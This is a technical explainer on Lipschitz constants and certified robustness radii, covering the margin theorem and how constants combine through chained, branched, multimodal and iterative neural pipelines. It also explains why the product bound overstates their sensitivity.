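# Lipschitz bounds for composed neural pipelines and the tightness of robustness certificates

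## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it certify a prediction?

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 3, any two inputs that are 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. A neural network that classifies images is a function that turns pixel values into a score for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. From the network's Lipschitz constant and its scores for one image, we can calculate a distance that the image would have to move before the prediction could change. A proof that the prediction for that image can't change within this distance is called a certificate, and the distance is called the certified radius.

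Many systems chain several trained networks into a pipeline. For example, an encoder turns an image or text into a vector, a generator turns the vector into an image, and a classifier labels the result. If each network has a Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is a valid bound for the whole pipeline. But that bound can be far larger than the pipeline's real sensitivity, which shrinks the certified radius in proportion. The same problem arises inside a single classifier, where it is easier to see.

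### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded for every image they tested, on networks for handwritten digits, on AlexNet (then a leading classifier of photographs) and on a large network trained on YouTube frames. People could hardly see the changes, yet AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. On the digits, a tailored change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard to read, left about half of them correctly classified. Testing a network on noisy images therefore gives little information about the worst case.

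Szegedy and colleagues also offered a partial explanation. Each layer of a network can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the next layer can enlarge it again. For the eight weight layers of AlexNet, they computed upper bounds on this factor of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Leaving out the normalisation layers, these multiply to roughly 790,000, which would allow a change of one millionth at the input to grow to about 0.8 at the output. They cautioned that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one rules them out.

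### Norms, constants and slopes

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. In general, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞ but about 0.55 in ℓ2, so a certified radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The norm and the maximum size define the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed able to make.

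The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The local Lipschitz constant is the same number when both inputs must lie in a stated region, such as a small ball around one image. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks apply to their internal values, shows how far apart the two can be. Its slope peaks at 1/4 in the middle, so its global constant is 1/4, but between the inputs 4 and 6 the curve is nearly flat and the local constant is below 0.02. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid a constant of 1. A bound of 1 is still valid, only four times larger than it needs to be. That ratio of a bound to the true constant is its looseness.

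A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Adding a fixed bias does not change the constant, because it shifts both outputs equally. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. This never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

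Calculus gives a second description of the Lipschitz constant, which works for a whole network. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its spectral norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change there. On a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest of these norms. It can't be larger because the output changes along each stretch of the line from x to x′ by at most the length of that stretch times the largest norm. ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, so Luo and colleagues use a generalised gradient there, built from the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points.

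### The certificate theorem and its proof

Let F be the score function of a classifier, with Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. Let M be its margin at an input x, the highest score minus the next highest. Then no change δ with

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

alters the decision. The scores here are the raw ones, before the softmax step that turns them into probabilities, since softmax leaves their order alone. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result, and a slightly shortened version of their argument runs as follows.

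Let the change δ move the winner's score by a and the score of any one rival class by b. The winner led this rival by at least M, so it now leads by at least M − |a| − |b|. The whole score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, and a and b are two components of that movement, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit, |a| + |b| is largest when |a| = |b| = L‖δ‖/√2, which gives a sum of √2·L‖δ‖. The remaining lead is therefore at least M − √2·L‖δ‖, which is positive when ‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L). The same bound holds for every rival, so no change smaller than M/(√2·L) can alter the prediction.

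A network with L = 10 and a margin of 2 at some image thus has a certified radius of about 0.14 there. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network.

The formula contains √2 because L‖δ‖ bounds the Euclidean distance that the whole score vector moves, so the winning score cannot fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival rises by L‖δ‖. Bounding the two scores separately would allow both changes and give a factor of 2. In general, the factor cannot be smaller than √2. Suppose the input is a single number x and the two classes have scores Lx/√2 and −Lx/√2. This function has Lipschitz constant L and margin √2·L·x at a positive x, so the certified radius is x, which is exactly the distance to zero, where the decision flips.

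For other ℓp norms, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and L is measured with the ℓp norm for both inputs and scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, states the theorem in this form and cites *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) for the formal proof. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same radius as c·M/L, with c = 2^(1/p)/2. In ℓ∞ the radius is M/(2L), because every score can change by up to L times the size of the input change at once.

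The earliest guarantee for an individual input is a year older and more local. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, compare the top-scoring class with one other class at a time. They bound the slope of the difference between the two scores inside a ball of radius R around the input, then divide the gap between the scores at the input by that bound to get a distance. The slope might be steeper outside the ball, so the guarantee is the smaller of this distance and R. A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but can include steeper slopes, so they search for the R that gives the largest guarantee. The result is exact for linear classifiers. Their proof requires scores with continuous derivatives, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive a guarantee that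 requires only Lipschitz continuity.

The difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L, by the argument in the proof above, so the local guarantee is never worse than the global one when the slopes are exact. But the global guarantee takes less computation. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out their local bound for neural networks with one hidden layer and noted that the effort rises quickly with depth, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues compute one bound on L per network and reuse it for every image.

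### From the computed bound to the decision boundary

Tsuzuku and colleagues also set out a chain of inequalities that organises most of the work on these certificates. For one input, in increasing order:

the radius from a computed upper bound on L  
≤ the radius from the true global constant  
≤ the radius from a suitable local constant  
≤ the distance to the decision boundary

A suitable local Lipschitz constant is one that holds within a ball of well-chosen radius R around the input. The guarantee then extends no further than R, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem.

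Computing the exact global Lipschitz constant of a large network is infeasible, so practitioners use an upper bound, usually the product of the layers' constants. If this bound is forty times the true constant, the certified radius is one-fortieth of what the true constant would give.

Using the local constant instead of the global one removes a different loss. The steepest point in the whole input space determines the global constant, and that point may be far from the image in question. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier is almost flat within each class and steep only at the transitions between classes, and a global constant reflects only those transitions. On their small networks for digits and photographs, the guarantee from the global constant was on average between 13% and 69% of the guarantee from the local one, depending on the data and the training. Both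 guarantees rest on computed bounds, so part of this gap may also come from looseness in those bounds.

The last inequality would remain even if we knew the local constant exactly, because that constant is the steepest slope in any direction anywhere in the ball. The √2 also allows for the worst case, in which the top class's score falls exactly as fast as the runner-up's rises. The scores usually change more slowly along the shortest path to the decision boundary.

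Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the three losses on a small convolutional network, once after ordinary training and once after training for large margins. For the large-margin training, they chose a radius c and added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, so that the correct class had to outscore the others by enough to certify that radius.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | Margin training |
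|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of the nearest adversarial example found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the factors multiply to about 82. The medians give a similar ratio, since the attack needed a change of 0.97 to fool the network and the certificate covered only 0.012. How the total splits between the rows is less certain, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find. Those estimates can be too low but not too high, so 39.9 may overstate the loss from calculation. The total does not depend on them, only on how close the attack came to the smallest change that would fool the network.

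On these numbers, the ordinary network's certificate was poor mostly because of the bound, and the network itself was much less fragile than 0.012 suggests. Margin training nearly closed the gap and raised the median certified radius to 1.02, which is larger than the median change that fooled the ordinary network. However, this was a small model, and the product bound multiplies across many more layers in a large one.

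### A large margin that disappears

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. An ordinary ResNet-56, a network 56 layers deep, classifies the photograph with a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its construction keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1 for any parameter values. Its certified radius on the same photograph is about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. That is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, but the 1-Lipschitz network's prediction is guaranteed to more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's margin reaches zero.

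Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its margins and its Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves the decision boundary where it was, so only the ratio M/L is meaningful. The theorem also implies that the ResNet's local Lipschitz constant near this photograph is at least about 100, since a margin of 10.2 vanishes over a distance of 0.07. The ResNet's decision actually flips at 0.07, whereas 0.24 is a minimum for the 1-Lipschitz network, whose true boundary may be farther away. The difference between the networks on this image may therefore be larger than the difference between the two distances, though one image does not establish how the networks compare on average.

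### Robust, certifiable, correct

A model is robust at an input if no change to that input below some size alters the model's decision. It is certifiable if a computation can prove this. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but that certificate covers only tiny changes if the classifier's margins are tiny.

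Certification also differs from complete verification, which takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that the decision holds throughout that radius or produces a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and known methods take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. A certificate only has to provide some safe radius. If an image has a certified radius of 0.1, a change of size 0.2 may or may not alter the decision, and a small certified radius is not evidence that an adversarial example is nearby. Randomised smoothing certifies a model's majority vote under random noise and gives the same kind of guarantee with high probability.

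A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, that prediction can have a large certified radius, and the network will then classify every image within the radius as a dog too. Definitions of certified robustness differ on whether the label must be correct. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, call a classifier certifiably robust at a point only if it gives the true label throughout the ball, whereas the certificate in Brau and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Since the true label of a new input isn't known in advance, only the weaker definition can be applied in practice.

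Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are actually stable out to ε. An attack within that radius gives an upper bound, because every input on which it succeeds is not robust.

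The two bounds can be far apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues applied margin training to a 16-layer network that reads house numbers from street photographs, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images. They could certify more than half of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.029. When an attack changed the images by 0.2, about seven times that radius, the network still classified 86.9% of them correctly.

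## How do the constants of an encoder, a generator and a classifier combine?

The constants multiply when the networks are chained. If an encoder has Lipschitz constant L1 and a generator has constant L2, two inputs a distance d apart have embeddings at most L1·d apart, and the two generated images are at most L2·L1·d apart. This argument does not depend on what is inside the networks, so the product rule for the layers of one network also holds for whole networks. Adding a classifier with constant L3 at the end multiplies the bound by L3.

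Suppose a pipeline's encoder has constant 4, its generator 6 and its classifier 3. The product bound is 72. If the classifier's margin for some input is 2, the certified radius is 2/(√2 · 72), or about 0.020. If the true constant from the input to the scores were 5, the radius would be 2/(√2 · 5), or about 0.28, more than fourteen times larger for the same networks and the same decision. Such gaps arise because the change that one stage stretches most is rarely the one that the next stage stretches most. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, call the product bound "usually quite loose".

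Working backwards from the classifier gives the same radius. The classifier alone has a certified radius of 2/(√2 · 3), about 0.47, around the generated image. The generator moves the image at most six times as far as the embedding moves, so the embedding can move by 0.079 without changing the predicted class. Dividing by the encoder's constant of 4 gives 0.020 again. The last stage can therefore have any kind of certificate in the norm used for the generator's output, as long as the earlier stages have known Lipschitz constants. A certificate for an earlier stage's decision would not be enough, because it doesn't limit how far that stage's output vector moves. For the same reason, majority-vote certificates from randomised smoothing cannot be multiplied along a chain.

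### Norms and regions at each interface

The proof of the product rule uses the distance between two embeddings twice, as the distance between the encoder's outputs and as the distance between the generator's inputs, so both constants must be defined using the same norm for that distance. Luo and colleagues define a constant for a function with the ℓp norm on its inputs and the ℓq norm on its outputs. Such constants can be multiplied only if the output norm of each stage is the input norm of the next.

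If the norms differ, we have to convert between them. The ℓ2 norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm, with equality when all entries have the same absolute value. Suppose the encoder's bound limits the ℓ∞ change of a 512-entry embedding and the generator's bound needs the ℓ2 change. The conversion multiplies the pipeline's bound by about 22.6, which would raise a bound of 72 to roughly 1,630. The factor grows with the number of entries passed between stages, and for a generated colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it would be about 443. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ adds no factor, because a vector's ℓ∞ norm never exceeds its ℓ2 norm.

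Any code that transforms data between two networks is also a stage with its own Lipschitz constant. If a generator produces pixel values from −1 to 1 and the classifier expects values from 0 to 1, the conversion halves every difference. If the classifier's preprocessing then divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, it multiplies differences by 4. The two steps together have a constant of 2, and leaving them out would make the certified radius twice as large as the proof justifies.

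Local constants need a further check because each one holds only on a stated region. Suppose the encoder has a local constant of 4 for all images within 0.1 of the original. The embedding can then move by up to 0.4, so the generator's bound must hold everywhere within 0.4 of the original embedding. If the generator's constant there is 6, the classifier's bound must hold within 2.4 of the original generated image. A classifier bound that holds only within a radius of 1 would not cover the images beyond it. The final certificate also cannot extend beyond the initial radius of 0.1. A loose bound early in the chain increases the product of the constants and also enlarges the regions that later bounds must cover, where the slopes may be steeper.

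### Residual connections and branches

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which gives x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant L and x moves by d, then g(x) moves by at most L·d, so the sum moves by at most (1 + L)·d. This bound allows for the case where x and g(x) move in the same direction, but their changes may cancel instead. If g(x) = −x, for example, then L is 1 and the bound is 2d, but the output is always zero.

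Two branches with constants L1 and L2 have a joint bound that depends on whether they share an input and on how the pipeline joins their outputs:

| | Outputs concatenated | Outputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input | √(L1² + L2²) | L1 + L2 |
| Separate inputs, one joint ℓ2 distance | the larger of L1 and L2 | √(L1² + L2²) |

The squared length of two concatenated vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. If both branches share an input that moves by ε, the squared change in the output is at most L1²ε² + L2²ε², which gives the top left entry. If the inputs are separate and move by ε1 and ε2, the squared change is at most L1²ε1² + L2²ε2². This is no more than the larger squared constant times the squared joint distance, ε1² + ε2². An attacker can reach this limit by changing only the input of the branch with the larger constant, so no smaller constant is valid.

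If two components have Lipschitz constants L1 and L2 and their inputs change by ε1 and ε2, the triangle inequality bounds the change in the sum of their outputs by L1ε1 + L2ε2. If they share an input that changes by ε, this bound is (L1 + L2)ε. For separate inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the change by √(L1² + L2²) times the joint Euclidean distance, √(ε1² + ε2²).

Tsuzuku and colleagues derived the rules for chains and for shared inputs in 2018. The distinction between shared and separate inputs is easy to overlook. *Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* (2021) proves a bound of √(L1² + L2²) for concatenated branches with separate inputs, which is valid but √2 times too large when the constants are equal. The proof bounds the change in each input by the joint change in both. Without this step, the bound is the larger of the two constants.

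These rules also cover connections that skip a stage. Suppose the classifier in the invented pipeline receives the embedding as well as the generated image. The direct path has constant 1 and the generator has constant 6. Both start from the same embedding, so their combined constant is at most √37, about 6.1, and the product for the whole pipeline rises only from 72 to 73. Luo and colleagues extend the bounds to any network whose connections contain no loops.

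### Separate budgets for image and text

A joint distance is awkward when one input is an image and the other a text embedding, because a change of 0.1 means something different in each. It is more informative to give each input its own budget. If the image moves by ε1 and the text embedding by ε2, and the model adds the scores from the two branches, the score vector moves by at most L1ε1 + L2ε2. By the margin theorem, the decision cannot change as long as

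L1·ε1 + L2·ε2 < M/√2.

The safe pairs (ε1, ε2) form a triangle in the plane. If L1 = 4 for the image, L2 = 1 for the text embedding and the margin is 2, the image alone can move by up to 0.35, and the text embedding alone by up to 1.41. If the image moves by 0.2, the text embedding can still move by up to 0.61.

*SAGG* (2026), which proposes a way to train multimodal classifiers on partly corrupted data, proves a certificate for this kind of model, in which each modality has its own encoder and a linear classifier combines the embeddings. The constant of a branch is its encoder's constant times the spectral norm of the classifier weights for that modality. The proof first derives a sum of separate terms, but the theorem then converts them to a joint distance. In the example above, that conversion shrinks the triangle to the largest quarter-circle that fits inside it, with a radius of 0.34.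 The text embedding's budget drops from 1.41 to 0.34 even when the image does not change. A corollary restores the full budget when only one modality changes, but it does not restore the pairs outside the quarter-circle in which both change.

*SAGG* also bounds each class score separately, so it divides the margin by 2 when √2 is enough. Using √2 makes every certified radius about 41% larger without changing the model.

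Many systems use late fusion, which weights each modality's scores before adding them. Weighting a branch by w multiplies its constant by w, so reducing the weight of a fragile modality enlarges its budget. But it also reduces that modality's contribution to the margin, so the net effect can be positive or negative. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on the joint radius for two modalities weighted this way.

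If the modalities interact before the scores are added, a change to the image can also alter the representation of the text. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) accounts for this by adding constants that measure how much a change in one modality affects the margin of another. The total effect of changing the image is then the sum of its effects on all the representations, and the safe region for two perturbation budgets is still a triangle.

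### Sum, concatenation and attention in multimodal autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input into an embedding and reconstructs the input from that embedding. In a multimodal autoencoder, each modality has its own encoder and decoder, and a fusion step between them combines the embeddings. *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (Altinses and Schwung, 2025) compares three fusion steps for camera images and sensor readings from robots.

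They give a constant of √(L1² + L2² + …) for concatenation and L1 + L2 + … for addition. These formulas apply when the encoders share an input, but their encoders have separate inputs. The bounds in the joint norm are then max(L1, L2, …) for concatenation and √(L1² + L2² + …) for addition. Concatenation has the smaller constant in both cases, by a factor of √n when n encoders have equal constants.

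However, a smaller constant for the fusion step does not necessarily reduce the constant of the whole system. Adding n embeddings is the same as concatenating them and applying a fixed linear map that adds the blocks, with spectral norm √n. A decoder that receives concatenated embeddings can learn such a map in its first layer. Altinses and Schwung state that their comparison assumes the same weights under both kinds of fusion, which separate training does not guarantee.

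Their attention step multiplies each modality's embedding by a coefficient, which is its average similarity to the other embeddings. To calculate a similarity, the step applies a learned matrix to each embedding and takes the inner product of the results. Doubling all the embeddings makes the coefficients four times larger and the fused vector eight times larger. The slope therefore grows with the size of the embeddings, and no global constant exists. If every embedding has norm at most R and every matrix has spectral norm at most W, they show that the constant is at most 4W²R². (This is a simpler kind of attention than the one in transformers, which needs its own bounds.)

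For embeddings of norm at most 1, this bound is below 1, and therefore below the constant of plain concatenation, when W is below 0.5. Altinses and Schwung also conclude that attention becomes more sensitive than addition once 4W² exceeds √2, but a larger upper bound shows only that the guarantee is weaker.

They then trained autoencoders on three simulated industrial datasets and one set of recordings from a real robot. On a simulated welding station, the estimated constants with addition and concatenation were more than ten times those with attention. In a simulated pick-and-place task, concatenation gave more consistent losses across ten training runs than addition, and attention gave the best results. But only the attention version normalised its embeddings and matrices and penalised large weights. When they tested these measures separately, normalisation held the estimated constant near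 1 and the penalty reduced it by a factor of about ten. Much of attention's advantage may therefore come from the regularisation, which could also be applied to the other two fusion steps.

The estimates cannot support a certificate either, because Altinses and Schwung took the largest value among random samples, which can miss the steepest point. The algorithm they list also measures how fast gradients change between two points, which matters for stable training but is different from how fast the output changes. This may explain why they report overall constants close to zero. An autoencoder that reproduces two different inputs must keep its outputs about as far apart as the inputs, so its end-to-end constant can't be far below 1.

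### Contrastive image–text scores

Contrastive models such as CLIP score how well an image matches a text by scaling their embeddings to length 1, taking the inner product, and dividing by a number called the temperature. With one text for each class, the model becomes a classifier that picks the class whose text scores highest.

Scaling embeddings to length 1 has no global Lipschitz constant, because two embeddings on opposite sides of the origin can be arbitrarily close and still end up a distance of 2 apart. On embeddings of norm at least r, the constant is 1/r. There, scaling to length 1 is the same as moving each embedding to the nearest point of the ball of radius r around the origin and then dividing by r. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, and the division contributes the factor 1/r.

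*Location Encoders* (2026) works through a complete example with SatCLIP, a model that turns geographic coordinates into embeddings. The encoder consists of fixed functions of the coordinates, a network with sine activations, and normalisation. The proof multiplies a bound for each piece and assumes that the embeddings have length at least ε before normalisation. It uses a factor of 2/ε for normalisation, although the slope there is at most 1/ε. The extra factor of 2 arises because the region of permitted embeddings has a hole around the origin. The straight line between two embeddings may cross this hole, so the proof uses a path around it. The nearest-point argument needs no path and gives 1/ε.

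The minimum norm r must hold for every input the certificate covers. Suppose an image encoder has constant 4 and produces an embedding of norm 10.8. For images within 0.2 of the original, the norm can fall by at most 0.8, so r = 10 and the normalised encoder has constant 0.4. Suppose also that the image's similarity is 0.30 with the best text and 0.25 with the next, and that the two texts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. The distance between the text embeddings is then √(2 − 2 · 0.8), or about 0.63, which is also the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The decision between these texts therefore can't change within a distance of 0.05/(0.63 · 0.4), or about 0.198, from the original image. This is within the 0.2 assumed when calculating r, so the certificate is valid.

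The general formula would give only a third of this radius for the same two scores, because it doesn't account for how the scores of similar texts mostly move together. With more than two texts, we repeat the calculation for every rival and take the smallest radius.

This calculation omits the temperature because it only rescales the scores, which leaves M/L unchanged. But if someone computes the margin after dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 and the constant before, the radius comes out a hundred times too large, and the certificate can be false.

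The softmax temperature matters when later stages use the probabilities rather than the predicted label. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, where earlier work had used 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 before applying softmax raises the constant to 50, which multiplies the product bound by 100.

If the text embedding can also change, the image–text similarity changes by at most the sum of the distances the two normalised embeddings move. The two encoders therefore again have separate budgets, with each encoder's Lipschitz constant divided by the minimum norm of its embeddings. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) assumes that the outputs of vision–language classifiers are Lipschitz in the prompt embedding. For contrastive scores this follows from the inner product, but it does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the text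 encoder that produces the embedding.

### Repeated passes

Some generators apply the same network many times, and each pass multiplies the bound by the network's constant. After ten passes, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a constant of 2, about 2.6 for 1.1, and about 0.35 for 0.9. Small differences around 1 therefore determine whether a long chain has a useful bound.

Many iterative generators add a small correction at each pass through a residual connection. If each correction has constant 0.06, each pass has a bound of 1.06, and fifty passes have a bound of about 18. The bound assumes that every correction pushes two nearby inputs further apart. A generator that pulls nearby inputs towards the same image could have a true constant well below 1, but the bound would still be about 18.

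A text-conditioned generator may also use the text embedding at every pass. Suppose each pass has constant 2 for the current image and 1 for the text embedding. A change of ε in the embedding then moves the first image by up to ε, the second by up to 2ε + ε = 3ε, and the tenth by up to 1,023ε. If the constant for the current image were 0.9 instead, the image could not move by more than 10ε after any number of passes.

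### Discrete steps

A product bound requires every stage to be continuous. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's label is discontinuous because it jumps at the decision boundary. Two images on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have different labels, so the label has no finite Lipschitz constant. Only the scores have one, and the product bound no longer applies once a pipeline replaces them with the argmax, the index of the highest score.

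Tokenisation has a similar effect at the start of a pipeline. It splits text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, and changing one entry replaces its embedding vector. A certificate for small changes to the embedding may therefore cover no other text. For example, if the certified radius is 0.1 and the nearest other token's embedding is 0.5 away, the certificate covers no replacement of that token.

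Sampling a token from a probability distribution is also discontinuous. Even if the program reuses the same random numbers, a tiny change in the probabilities can change which token is chosen. The probabilities themselves have a Lipschitz bound, so we can bound how much the probability of any set of tokens increases. But converting an ℓ2 bound on the change in the probability vector into this bound multiplies it by √V/2 for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 112 for 50,000 tokens.

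A proof can continue past a discrete step if the discrete choice has its own certificate. Suppose a classifier's label selects the prompt for a generator, and the label has a certified radius of 0.1. For any input change smaller than 0.1, the generator receives the same prompt. If it receives nothing else that depends on the input, its output does not change, whatever its Lipschitz constant. If it also receives the image, we calculate a second radius with the prompt held fixed, and the pipeline's certified radius is the smaller of the two.

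The same argument applies to a model that describes an image by always choosing the highest-scoring next token. As long as the earlier tokens stay the same, the scores for the next token depend only on the image, and their margin gives a radius for that choice. The certificate for the whole description is the smallest of these radii. If nineteen tokens have a radius of 0.3 and one near-tie has a radius of 0.001, the description is certified only up to 0.001. The constants of successive passes do not multiply, because an unchanged token carries none of the perturbation into the next pass.

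## Why does the product of the constants overstate the pipeline's sensitivity?

For example, a pipeline might have two linear stages, each of which takes and returns two numbers. The first stage multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, so its matrix is diag(10, 0.1). The second stage swaps these factors, so its matrix is diag(0.1, 10). Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the whole pipeline returns its input unchanged, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

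The bound multiplies two worst cases that never occur together. The first stage multiplies a change by ten only if the change is in the first number, and the second stage then divides that change by ten. The product is exact only if each stage maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next stage stretches most. If both stages had the matrix diag(10, 0.1), the true constant would be 100. Rotating the first stage's output by 60 degrees before the second stage would reduce the constant to about 50, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half.

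### Misaligned layers

The same condition applies to the layers inside a network, where an activation function sits between each pair of consecutive weight matrices. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that activation functions can do little to align one matrix with the next. For a small change, a ReLU layer either keeps or removes each entry, so it cannot rotate the change towards the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

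Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that the output direction each weight matrix amplifies most lines up exactly with the input direction the next matrix amplifies most. The overlap between these two unit vectors, which is the sum of the products of their entries, would then be 1. If the directions are random, the overlap in high dimensions is close to zero because the positive and negative products nearly cancel. A ReLU layer between the matrices can increase the overlap by removing entries, but even if it removes every entry with a negative product, the remaining sum approaches only 1/π, or about 0.32. The product bound is therefore too large by a factor of about π at each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so its bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

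This calculation assumes that every matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. If several directions have similar stretch factors, a change that misses the most stretched direction can still grow, so the product overstates the sensitivity by less. Combettes and Pesquet generated 1,000 random three-layer ReLU networks with 8 inputs and 3 outputs. For each network, they calculated the largest stretch over all combinations of active and inactive neurons, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. On average, it was 45% of the product bound. The true constants may be lower still, since some of those combinations may not occur for any input.

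Cancellation between positive and negative weights causes part of the overstatement. Combettes and Pesquet prove that if all the weights are non-negative, we can bound the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the matrices first and taking the spectral norm of the result, which is never larger than the product of the separate norms.

Misalignment also occurs where branches meet. *LipsAM* (2026), a paper on networks for recovering audio signals, analyses a design that sends its input through a subnetwork with constant L and subtracts the positive part of the result from the original input. The pair of signals entering the subtraction has a constant of at most √(L² + 1), and the subtraction has a constant of √2, so the product bound is √2 · √(L² + 1). Adding the largest possible changes in the two signals gives a bound of 1 + L. For L = 9, the product bound is 12.8 and the additive bound is 10.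 The two agree only at L = 1, because the subtraction is most sensitive when the changes in both signals are equal in size.

### Dead neurons and biases

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, construct small networks that isolate four other causes of looseness. The simplest involves a dead neuron, which is a neuron whose output is the same for every input. Their example has two steps:

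y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

Since y is never negative, the second ReLU never receives a positive input, and z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product bound is one million.

Biases can also make the product overstate the sensitivity, even when no neurons are dead. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, the product bound is exact for a single layer with a square weight matrix, biases and an activation function. It is exact because some input puts every neuron at its steepest slope at once. But when a second weight matrix combines the neurons' outputs, the biases determine whether their slopes add up or cancel.

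They prove that for both ReLU and tanh (an S-shaped activation function), there are networks with one input, d hidden neurons and one output whose product bound grows in proportion to d. For fixed weights, the true constant of these networks ranges from 0 to a value also proportional to d, depending on the biases. In the ReLU construction, every hidden neuron receives the input with weight 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √d, so the product bound is d.

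For d = 100, the product bound is 100 whether the biases are all 1 or alternate between 1 and −1. If they are all 1, every neuron computes the same number, the output weights cancel these numbers in pairs, and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate, only the neurons with output weight −1 are active for inputs between −1 and 1, so the slope there is −50.

A second theorem gives a similar construction for sine activations, in which the bound is exact for one set of biases and the true constant is 0 for another. The overestimate can also compound with depth. A factor of 4 at each of ten layers would make the bound about a million times too large.

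Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can give tighter bounds than the product by using the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU lies between 0 and 1. But Kuang and colleagues point out that these methods do not use the biases, so their bounds must hold for the worst possible ones. In the example with 100 neurons, such a method cannot give a bound below 50, even when the actual biases make the output constant.

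These methods also fail to account for the dead neuron. The identity function has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it satisfies the same slope condition as ReLU. If we replace both ReLUs in the example with the identity, the network multiplies its input by minus one million. A bound computed only from the weights and the range of slopes must also hold for that network, so it cannot be below one million.

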